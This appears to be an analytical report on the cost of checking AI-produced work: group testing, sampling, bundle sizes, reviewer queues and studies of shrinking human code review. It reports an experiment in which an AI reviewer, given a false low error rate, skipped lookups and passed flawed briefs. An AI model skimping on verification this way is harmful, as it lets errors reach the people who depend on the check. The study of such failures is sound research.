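Pieces that work separately can also fail together. If one AI agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, each change passes alone but the merged program breaks. Testing each change separately after the group fails then finds no fault. *Nested Group Testing Procedures for Screening* (2021) describes a refinement of Dorfman's method that skips the last test when a group fails and all its other members pass, on the ground that the last one must be faulty. If the changes interact, this rule would label whichever change came last as faulty. Najafi and colleagues count a batch as flaky if it fails and no single change turns out to be at fault,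 so a batch that fails because of an interaction would also count as flaky.

Such a failure is a reason to test changes together even if each has already passed alone. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) describes how the software company SAP does this for its HANA database. Every day, changes that have individually passed a first round of tests go through a larger suite together. The paper examines 23 failures from the summer of 2022, in batches that averaged about 18 changes. A method that ranks changes by how likely they are to have caused the failure put the right one first in 43% of the failures and among the top five in 87%. A person could therefore often find the cause by looking at five changes instead of eighteen.

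Finally, the test itself can miss an error. Matching totals don't show that AI put an expense in the right category, and a test suite can pass ten changes because none of its tests covers what they altered. Retesting adds a second chance to miss. A faulty item must fail once in its group and once alone before anyone flags it, so if each test independently catches 90% of faults, the only faulty item in a group gets flagged just 81% of the time. Aldridge and Ellis likewise find that, in testing for infections, Dorfman's method misses slightly more cases than individual tests but raises far fewer false alarms. Retesting causes fewer extra misses in software, because a test that can expose a fault usually does so every time. But a fault that no test covers will go undetected whatever the size of the group.

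### Reading only a sample

Where no group test exists, the checker can read some of the pieces and judge the rest by them. Manufacturers do this with deliveries of parts, using a method called acceptance sampling. The buyer inspects a random sample and accepts the whole delivery if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes such a plan with a curve that shows the chance of acceptance at each defect rate. The customer's risk is the chance of acceptance at a defect rate that the buyer would want to reject.

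If a plan inspects ten pieces from a large set and accepts the set only when all ten are good, the chance of acceptance is (1 − *p*)^10, where *p* is the error rate. The plan accepts 82% of sets with an error rate of 2%, 60% of those with 5% and 35% of those with 10%. The customer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a bad set, drops near 5% only when about a quarter of the pieces are wrong. Dorfman rejects sampling for his own purpose because it cannot find every defective unit.

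According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), the statistician W. Edwards Deming called acceptance sampling a waste of money that guarantees some customers will get defective products, and proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule and lists its assumptions, including that there is only one kind of part, that the firm tests the final product before it leaves, and that a bad part always makes the product fail.

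Let *L* be the cost of an escaped error beyond the cost of fixing it during the check. Checking one more piece costs *v* and saves *pL* on average. If *pL* is greater than *v*, every piece is worth checking, and otherwise none is. Because the same comparison applies to each piece, checking half the set always costs more than the better of checking all of it or none.

### The smallest set worth checking

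Deming's rule has no fixed cost. Adding one gives a minimum size (the derivation is the author's own). Checking a whole set costs *F* + *vn* and avoids an expected loss of *pnL*. It pays when *n*(*pL* − *v*) is greater than *F*, or

*n* > *F*/(*pL* − *v*),

provided that *pL* is greater than *v*. Reading only part of the set still cannot be best, since a checker who has already paid *F* gains the same amount from each further piece.

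Suppose a checking session takes 30 minutes to prepare, each piece takes 5 minutes to read, AI gets 2% of pieces wrong, and each missed error wastes 600 minutes. The expected loss is 12 minutes per unchecked piece, so reading a piece saves a net 7 minutes, not counting preparation. The session saves time overall only if it covers more than 30/7 ≈ 4.3 pieces, which means at least five. The table gives results for other error rates.

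| Error rate | Expected loss per unchecked piece | Smallest set worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3 minutes | None |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 31 |
| 2% | 12 minutes | 5 |
| 5% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 10% | 60 minutes | 1 |

The smallest set worth checking rises steeply as the error rate falls toward the tipping point, which is 0.83% here. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% raises the minimum from 5 pieces to 31. An imperfect check also raises it. If the reader catches only 80% of errors, the expected saving at a 2% error rate drops to 9.6 minutes per piece, and the minimum becomes 7 pieces. A set that is too small to check now may become worth checking if similar work is added later.

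To use the rule, a checker must know *p*, but one sample reveals little about it. If ten pieces contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below the tipping point of 0.83%, a checker would have to read about 360 pieces in a row without finding an error. A single set of ten or forty therefore can't settle whether checking is worthwhile, but a checker can settle it by logging errors over many sets, as long as the kind of work and the AI model stay much the same.

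### Errors with a common cause

We have assumed so far that each piece fails independently, but pieces from one request can share a mistake. If AI reads "last year" as the calendar year and the client meant the financial year, all forty briefs will have the wrong figures. The best way to check for shared mistakes can be very different from the best way to check for independent ones, even when the average error rate is the same.

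The next table uses the same costs for a set of forty pieces, with an average error rate of 2%. In the middle column, errors are independent. In the last column, 2% of sets are wrong throughout, the others have no errors, and anyone who checks a single piece notices the fault and has the whole set redone. (The figures are the author's own and leave out the time to redo the work.)

| What the checker reads | Expected minutes, independent errors | Expected minutes, common cause |
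|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480 | 480 |
| One piece | 503 | 35 |
| All forty | 230 | 230 |

Reading only one piece is by far the best choice if errors have a common cause, although it is the worst if they are independent. Deming's rule fails when the cause is common because the checker learns about the other thirty-nine pieces from the first, so reading it is worth much more than reading the next. Detecting a cause that affects only some pieces takes a slightly larger sample. If it spoils 30% of a large set, five random pieces will include a bad one 83% of the time, and ten will 97% of the time.

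The danger is that a common cause can produce errors the check doesn't detect. If errors are independent, only about one in a thousand sets of forty pieces contains five or more bad ones. With the common cause, all forty pieces are bad in one set in fifty, which at 600 minutes of damage each comes to 400 hours. Reading more of the set doesn't help if the reviewer only compares the briefs with one another, since they will all match. The reviewer needs to compare at least one brief with the original request and the source data. Checking every piece in one sitting can also spread a reviewer's mistake across the set, because someone who misremembers the request at the start will apply the wrong standard to every piece.

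Group testing takes fewer tests when errors have a common cause, as the owncloud project suggests, but only if the affected pieces are in the same group. Suppose AI made 64 small code changes, eight for each of eight requests, but misread one request and got all eight changes for it wrong. If each group holds the changes from one request, one group fails, and the server runs 8 group tests and 8 separate ones, or 16 in total. If each group holds one change from every request, all eight groups fail and the server runs 72 tests, more than the 64 needed without groups.

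The opposite arrangement works better when the reader checks only a sample. A sample with one change from each request always includes one of the bad ones. Eight changes drawn at random from the 64 miss all the bad ones 32% of the time, and eight changes from a single request miss them 87.5% of the time.

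## How large bundles go wrong: missed errors and waiting

Most of the formulas so far assume that a check finds every error, or the same share of errors whatever the size of the bundle. But that share depends on how long the reviewer looks at each piece, and a reviewer with forty pieces and one hour has an average of ninety seconds for each. A large bundle can therefore seem to take little effort to check only because the reviewer misses more. It also takes longer to fill, so people wait longer for the work, and the AI may repeat a mistake many times before anyone sees it.

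### How long to look for an error

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo treats a check as a search, using a formula that Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen minutes finds 95%.

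The best time to stop depends on the damage an error would do. Let *L* again be the cost of an escaped error beyond the cost of fixing it during the check. After *V* minutes, the chance that the draft contains an error the checker hasn't found is *p*e^(−*V*/κ). One more minute would find such an error with a chance of about 1/κ, so it saves *p*e^(−*V*/κ)*L*/κ minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile as long as this saving is greater than the minute it takes, which gives a checking time of

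*V* = κ ln(*pL*/κ).

In Lijo's example, an error that escapes the check takes up 600 minutes and a repair during the check takes 10, so *L* is 590. With κ at 5 minutes, the best checking time is 8.9 minutes if AI gets 5% of drafts wrong and 12.3 minutes if it gets 10% wrong. In both cases, the checker stops when the chance of an undiscovered error has fallen to κ/*L*, or 0.85%.

A more accurate AI therefore shortens the check but doesn't reduce escaped errors, unless its own error rate is below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce escaped errors. For example, if AI attached a source to every figure and this halved κ, the escape rate would halve too.

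These results assume that each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, there are no false alarms, and the checker decides in advance how long to look. When Lijo tried other search formulas, the escape rate no longer stayed constant as AI improved.

### Why over-trust looks efficient

The checker has to act on a belief about the error rate, and that belief can be wrong. Suppose AI gets 10% of drafts wrong but the checker believes it's 1%. By the formula, the checker then spends 0.8 minutes on each draft instead of 12.3. Including the repairs that no longer happen, this saves about 12 minutes per draft at first. But the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds about 46 minutes per draft later on, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

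In general, if the checker underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m* and still does some checking, the loss per draft is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten adds only about 7 minutes, because the extra checking time grows slowly. A checker who is unsure how good the AI is should therefore assume it is worse than it seems. The exact loss depends on the search formula, but Lijo proves that under any formula, trusting the AI too much never makes the work take longer or reduces the number of escaped errors.

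### One hour spread over more items

The same search formula shows what happens when a reviewer's time doesn't grow with the bundle (this extension is the author's own). Say the reviewer has already loaded the context and divides 60 minutes of reading equally among *n* items. Each item gets 60/*n* minutes, and the expected number of escaped errors is

*np*e^(−60/(*n*κ)).

The table uses κ = 5 minutes and *p* = 0.05. The last column adds the reading time per item to the expected damage, counting each escaped error as 590 minutes.

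| Items in the hour | Minutes per item | Errors present | Errors found | Errors escaped | Minutes per item, with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 15.9 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.52 | 1.48 | 23.4 |

A bundle of forty items contains ten times as many errors as a bundle of four, but about 150 times as many go undetected. In a bundle of seven, each item gets close to the best checking time of 8.9 minutes. In a bundle of four, each item gets more checking time than it needs.

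The reviewer in these sittings has a fixed amount of attention and no fixed cost. Giving forty items the same scrutiny as four would take ten hours, but the reviewer still spends only one, so the time per item falls from 15 minutes to 1.5. Someone who timed the sittings and fitted a line to them would find a fixed cost of 60 minutes and a variable cost of zero, which would wrongly suggest an ideal case for bundling.

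The reviewer's record of errors found is also misleading. With four items in the hour, the reviewer finds an error in 4.7% of them, close to the true rate. With forty, the reviewer finds an error in only 1.3%, so the AI seems to have improved almost fourfold. A reviewer who believed this would trust the AI too much, conclude that each item needed about two minutes instead of nine, and so think large bundles were safe.

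Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a related argument about institutions such as patent offices and courts. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs fits within the hours available. Beyond that point, they detect a smaller share of errors. Undetected errors increase with the number of submissions, but the institution can respond only to those it detects. Naito describes the constraint as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated with data.

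### Telling a real saving from less scrutiny

An auditor should recheck work that has already passed to find out whether larger bundles save time or just lead reviewers to miss more errors. The auditor should draw accepted items at random from bundles of each size and check them thoroughly, without knowing which bundle they came from. The saving is real if the share of accepted items with errors is the same at every bundle size. If that share rises with size, part of the apparent saving comes from less careful review.

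The auditor will miss some errors too. As Lijo points out, missing the same share in every group makes the difference between groups look smaller but can't create one where none exists.

If a larger bundle saves time but lets more errors through, the useful figure is what Lijo calls the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved divided by the extra errors. Going from 12 items an hour to 40 saves 3.5 minutes per item and raises the escape rate from 1.8% to 3.7%. The break-even cost is therefore about 188 minutes, so the larger bundle is worthwhile only if an escaped error does less damage than that.

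Such audits need many items, because escaped errors are rare. An auditor would need about 250 accepted items at each pace to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the escape rate at four items an hour (0.25%) and the rate at forty (3.7%). Planting known errors is quicker. The reviewer should find 95% of them in the small bundles and 26% in the large ones, so a dozen planted errors at each size would usually reveal the difference. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so it is best to use them for frequent tests and confirm the result with an occasional audit.

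### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of the theory in 540 sessions with AI agents. In the main experiments, a reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. The company filings were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer couldn't already know the figures. Each draft contained either no error or one wrong figure planted by Lijo, such as a number from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time and needed nine lookups to check every figure. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every figure therefore saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

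In one part of the experiment, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. As the theory predicts, the reviewer checked more when the rate was higher, but the increase wasn't gradual. In 96% of 120 reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews, while at 10% and above it checked every line in every review.

Partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors and three lookups caught about half. The formula for *V* therefore describes the average of these reviews but not any single review. If other AI reviewers act the same way, a small change in the stated error rate could lead them to skip checking an entire bundle.

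Lijo then tested over-trust with 40 drafts and a true error rate of 30%. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it checked every draft and no errors escaped. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to a loss of 135 minutes per draft from escaped errors.

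Warning the reviewer to treat such claims as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so poor judgment of the evidence was not the problem. All the escaped errors were in drafts where it looked up no such line.

The experiment was limited to one reviewer model and one kind of task, with planted errors and no human participants. One independent researcher ran it. The 22.5% comes from only 40 drafts, so the 95% interval runs from 10% to 35%. The instructions stated the costs, and a reviewer who wasn't told them might check differently. In another part of the study, the reviewer checked every line when it had no information about the AI that wrote the drafts. The experiment also couldn't show whether the escape rate stays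 constant as AI improves, because nine lookups always found the error.

### Evidence from people

Lijo compares the result with an experiment on management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. Some of the consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, for a task it handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were correct. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were correct. Using AI therefore saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. The consultants seem to have trusted GPT-4 too much, but Lijo notes that they may also have checked little because a mistake in an experiment had few consequences.

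The best evidence on the effects of having less time for each item predates generative AI. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed US patent examiners through more than a million applications that the Patent Office decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on each application. Each promotion cut the allotted time by 10 to 15%, so an examiner who rose from a junior grade to a senior one ended up with about half as much time per application.

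When patent examiners had less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness, a ground that takes especially long to justify. Halving their time raised the share of applications they granted by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The additional patents were probably weaker, since their inventors were less likely to obtain a patent for the same invention in Europe or Japan.

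Frakes and Wasserman found this result even though more senior examiners should be better at finding problems. They compared each examiner's decisions at different times and controlled for years of experience. Applications were also assigned mostly at random within each technical field. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the same researchers later estimated that doubling examination time would lower the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

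Hurried examiners mostly err by granting applications they should have rejected, because the law requires them to grant any application they can't give a reason to reject. Many checks of AI work also default to acceptance when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. In Lijo's search formula, halving the time raises the share of missed errors from 5% to 22%, and every miss results in an acceptance.

The patent study shows that scrutiny falls when people must get through more items in the same hours. It doesn't test bundling, because examiners handled each application separately. It also had no independent list of which patents were truly invalid. Reduced scrutiny may soon matter to patent offices again. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

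For software, the evidence is more recent but less direct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organizations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Human reviewers left fewer and fewer comments per thousand lines of changed code, which suggests they paid less attention to each line. But this rate would also fall if AI wrote longer code that needed no more comments than before.

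The share of changes made without AI that received any human review stayed at about 80%. The share was typically about 8 points lower for changes made with AI, but that gap disappeared after adjusting for who submitted them. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the share fell below 30%. That group's share was already only about 50% before coding agents existed, so part of the difference reflects who these people are or how their projects work.

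Two other studies of code review differ on how much scrutiny AI-produced changes get. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and that outsiders' changes got less scrutiny than core developers' changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes merged faster on average than human ones, possibly because they were smaller, but that changes from four of the five agents received more comments each than human changes did. None of these studies measures how many errors reviewers miss in large changes compared with small ones, which someone choosing a bundle size would need to know.

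### When items arrive over time

Even a reviewer who gives every item enough attention has to decide how long to let work pile up. Suppose AI finishes λ items a day at a steady pace, and a person checks them whenever *n* are ready. The first item waits for all the others and the last one doesn't wait, so the average wait is (*n* − 1)/(2λ) days. If each day that an item waits costs *w* minutes, the cost per item (the author's own formula) is

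*F*/*n* + *v* + *w*(*n* − 1)/(2λ).

Setting the slope to zero gives the best size:

*n* = √(2*F*λ/*w*).

This is Harris's lot-size formula with waiting time in place of storage costs. Suppose the fixed time to check a bundle, *F*, is 30 minutes, AI finishes 10 items a day, and each day an item waits counts as 6 minutes lost. The best bundle size is then √100, or 10, which means one check a day. The total is 5.7 minutes per item, made up of 3 minutes of fixed checking time and 2.7 minutes for waiting. Bundles of 5 and 20 both take 7.2 minutes per item, so halving or doubling the best size adds only 1.5 minutes per item.

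The best size changes slowly because of the square root. If AI produces four times as many items, the best size only doubles, to 20, and the bundle fills in half a day instead of a whole one. If waiting costs ten times as much, the best size falls to about 3. Urgent items should therefore have their own smaller bundles, or they will wait for work that nobody needs yet. The variable cost *v* doesn't affect the best size, as long as the reviewer spends that time on every item.

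Waiting can also make the work itself worse. If AI misreads an instruction on Monday morning and the first check is on Monday evening, every item it finishes in between may contain the same mistake. Let *h* be the chance that such a recurring mistake starts with any given item, and *r* the time needed to redo each affected item. A mistake that starts partway through a bundle spoils about half of it on average, which adds roughly *hrn*/2 minutes per item. The best size is then

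*n* = √(2*F*/(*w*/λ + *hr*)).

With *h* = 2% and *r* = 30 minutes, the best bundle size in the example falls from 10 to 7. If other people build on the faulty items before the check, *r* also includes their lost work, and the bundle should be even smaller. Checking the first item of a new kind immediately often works better than making every bundle small.

### The reviewer's queue

The square-root formula assumes that a reviewer is free whenever a bundle is ready. In practice the reviewer may be busy with other work, and bundles then have to queue. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, study this problem with a model in which tasks arrive at random and compete for the attention of one human team. The average wait before the team starts on a task is

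(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ((1 + *c*²)/2) × *m*.

Here *m* is the average human time per task, including any later repairs, and ρ is the share of the team's time in use. The variability *c*² is the variance of the time per task divided by *m*². As ρ approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. The wait also grows with variability, because one very long task delays every task behind it.

In their example, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, the team spends half an hour reviewing each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that review misses, and reworking these later takes 2.3 hours on average. The mean time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but the variability rises from 0.10 to 1.25. The table applies the formula to these values.

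| Tasks per hour | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.90 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |

AI saves 15% of the team's time, but it shortens the wait only when the team would otherwise be close to overload. If the team has plenty of spare capacity, the wait gets longer. Hurried reviews can also take more time than they save. If cutting the review to fifteen minutes doubled the escaped errors to 30%, the average time per task would rise from 0.85 hours to 0.95.

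A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check less, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the tasks behind it. If a minute of checking takes up θ minutes in total, including these delays, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile rises from κ/*L* to θκ/*L* (Bartolucci and Vivo's threshold, in the symbols used here). With Lijo's values and θ = 3, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 2.5%. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer then spends 3.4 minutes on a draft instead of 8.9 and misses three times as many errors.

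In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, the number of arriving drafts stays the same, but more of them look risky. The queue lengthens because each draft needs more attention, and the risk threshold for checking a draft rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers therefore skip more drafts just as the drafts become more dangerous. Even careful reviewers would do this, because it is the optimal response once the queue exists. The result is purely theoretical, and the model treats all reviewers as one team with the same skills.

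Bundling can relieve the queue by reducing the fixed cost per item. If items arrive at λ per hour and a check takes *F* + *vn* minutes, the reviewer can keep up only if λ(*F*/*n* + *v*) is less than 60. This sets a minimum bundle size of

*n* > λ*F*/(60 − λ*v*).

The next table uses *F* = 20 minutes, *v* = 2 minutes and 10 items an hour, so the minimum bundle size is just above 5. The queue waits are this report's own estimates, based on an approximation for less random arrivals that Bartolucci and Vivo also describe.

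| Items per bundle | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average wait for the bundle to fill | Average wait in the queue | Total wait before the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 12 minutes | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 89% | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 8 | 75% | 21 minutes | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 27 minutes | 4 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 57 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 58 minutes |

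For a busy reviewer, a slightly larger bundle can therefore shorten the wait. Increasing the bundle from six items to eight adds six minutes while it fills but saves fourteen minutes in the queue. Bundles larger than eight only add delay.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to review at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

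The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of close attention and approving the extra work without it. But a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, and AI tools may have made some human comments unnecessary.

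Changes also took longer to merge. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose to a peak of about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in 2026. For changes that received a human comment, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in output. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by sending work around human reviewers, not by reviewing faster.

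Gains in writing code often seem to shrink before release. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers in which coding agents raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Possible reasons include review, testing, integration and limited demand for new releases.

Quality didn't obviously drop at the company when there was less human review. The share of pull requests that merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell a little. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden deterioration. If the new code had regularly broken the product, the company would probably have undone more of it.

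However, the merge rate is a poor measure of how well reviewers examined the code, because good code with strict reviewers and bad code with lenient ones can both produce a high rate. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, are more informative because they happen after review, but they reflect only the errors that somebody noticed and fixed by removing the whole change.

Review could therefore get much worse while the revert rate barely changes. If 5% of changes contain an error and review goes from catching 80% of them to catching 40%, the share of merged changes with an error rises from about 1% to 3%. If one in twenty escaped errors leads to a revert, the revert rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points (these figures are the author's own). Normal monthly variation could easily hide that increase.

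He and colleagues also looked at later bug fixes. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to submit a fix to the same repository, but they were also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount, which suggests they were busier overall. The test misses errors that someone else fixed or that were found after that week. Over the whole period, heavier AI use was associated with a 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes per developer, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The records don't show whether those fixes were for old errors or for new ones that AI had introduced.

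Flat reverts have at least three possible explanations. The AI reviewers may catch what people used to catch, the human reviews that disappeared may never have caught much, or undiscovered errors may be building up. A blind audit would help distinguish between these explanations by comparing merged changes that received a human comment, a silent approval or only an AI review. It would have to compare changes of similar size and risk, because the company may have sent its safest changes through with the least review.

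## The cost no bundle removes, and what else can lower it

Bundling spreads the fixed cost of a check over more pieces, but each new bundle incurs the full cost again. Even if AI never made a mistake, a person who kept checking would still incur *F* for every chain and *F* + *vn* for every set of *n* separate items. This remaining cost is the verification floor. In the two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the job still takes 4 minutes with a perfect AI, all spent on the check.

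An endless bundle would shrink the fixed cost per piece to nothing, but errors, waiting and a shortage of related work all end a bundle sooner. In the earlier example with a 30-minute fixed cost and ten items a day, the best plan was one check a day, so the fixed part takes half an hour every day. With four times as many items, the best bundle doubles, so the reviewer makes two checks a day and spends an hour on the fixed part. In general, with λ items a day and a waiting cost of *w* minutes per item per day, the fixed part takes

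√(*F*λ*w*/2)

minutes a day at the best bundle size (the author's own formula). Halving *F* lowers this by only 29%, because smaller bundles become worthwhile, although people also wait less for the work.

Better AI raises only the limit that errors place on how many steps can be bundled. The data scientist's workflow has three AI steps, so an AI that could run a hundred steps without a mistake would still return a report after three.

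### The most that AI can speed up a job

Suppose a job takes *H* minutes by hand. With AI, the person spends *P* minutes describing it, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking. Repairs can only add to this, so, as Lijo points out, the speedup is at most

*H*/(*P* + *L* + *V*).

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about computers. The part of a job that a tool can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get.

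*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from 44 occupations, gives figures for a workflow in which an expert reviews every output. On its 220 public tasks, experts need an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft, and graders preferred its draft to a human expert's 39% of the time. The speedup of roughly 100 times that OpenAI announced for these tasks counts only the AI's time. With review included, the speedup is at most 404/113.5, or about 3.6 times.

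The estimated gain is much smaller. If the expert reviews one draft and does the task by hand whenever the draft falls short, the average time is 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average is 113.5/0.39, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39. This is the same calculation as for a chain that restarts after each failed check. In both cases, AI saves time only if more than about 28% of drafts (113.5/404) are good enough.

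Lijo's October 2026 reanalysis still uses these 2025 results, though newer models probably produce good drafts more often. The table shows how more frequent good drafts would change the speedup if review took as long as before (the author's calculations, apart from the estimates for GPT-5). The last column shows the speedup if review took half as long.

| Drafts that are good enough | One draft, then by hand | New drafts until one is good | New drafts, with review twice as quick |
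|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.8 |

For someone who keeps asking for new drafts, halving the review time helps as much as raising the share of good drafts from 39% to 75%. Bundling could provide part of that reduction. If half of the 109 minutes were fixed and ten related drafts shared that half, the ceiling would rise to about 6.3, and no bundle could raise it above 6.8. *GDPval* doesn't separate the fixed part of the review time from the part that each draft adds.

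The 109 minutes are also only a rough estimate of how long a real review takes. The graders ranked two or more unlabelled versions of the same work, which probably takes longer than reading one. But they didn't have to sign the result, and a reviewer who did might check it more carefully. The 39% also reflects a demanding standard, since a draft can be usable without being better than an expert's. A failed draft may need only a small repair, so Lijo puts the one-draft speedup anywhere from 1.12 to 3.56. None of these figures accounts for errors that the review misses, even though two human experts agreed on only 71% of the comparisons.

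### The smallest job worth delegating

When checking a job would take longer than doing it, it is faster to do the job by hand. With *F* = 20 minutes, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.95, a single piece with its own check takes 23.2 minutes on average, so giving AI one five-minute email takes far longer than writing it by hand.

Several small jobs can reach the minimum together. If each takes *h* minutes by hand, delegating *n* of them saves time when *hn* is greater than (*F* + *vn*)/*q*. This gives

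*n* > *F*/(*qh* − *v*),

provided that *qh* is greater than *v* (the derivation is the author's own). The variable cost should include any time spent describing each piece to the AI.

| Minutes per piece by hand | Smallest bundle worth delegating | Total minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – |
| 3 | 24 | 72 |
| 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 30 | 1 | 30 |

Very small pieces need a larger total because checking each one takes up most of the time that delegating it saves. The table also assumes that the pieces share a context. If each five-minute job required its own context, at 15 minutes each, no number of them would be worth delegating.

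Reviewers can also check a small job during a review that would happen anyway. Including a five-minute fix in a review of the same project adds about 2.1 minutes. When a chain of steps has a fixed check, adding a step only increases the risk of failure. That is why AI ended up with a six-minute step that people did faster than AI in the example from Demirer and colleagues.

If *F* fell from 20 minutes to 5, two five-minute jobs would be enough instead of eight. A quicker check therefore raises the ceiling on long jobs and makes more short jobs worth delegating.

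### Citations and stated confidence

A reviewer can skip part of a bundle if the AI points out where it has probably made mistakes. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested this on six kinds of document work that financial firms do, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling account balances. Four AI models did each kind of work in three ways: with no extra instructions, with a citation and a stated confidence for each answer, and with a further pass in which the AI reread its own output.

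Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the least confident answers first and wants at most 1% of all answers to remain wrong. Ahuja chose the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version of the tool | Share of output to review | Stayed within the 1% limit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 100% | 20 of 20 configurations | 9.7 s |
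| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Also rereads its output | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

The 100% follows from the method, since a reviewer with no confidence ratings has no basis for skipping anything. The 49% was measured, but in three of 20 configurations the skipped half contained too many errors. The version with rereading breaks the limit in four configurations and the version without it in three, which is hardly a difference, although Ahuja calls the version with rereading the only one that breaks the limit.

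The confidence ratings were only modestly informative. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 63% of the time overall, compared with 50% by chance. For summaries of real company filings, the figure was 52%, so the ratings would give someone reviewing such summaries almost no help. Four of the six tasks also used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones.

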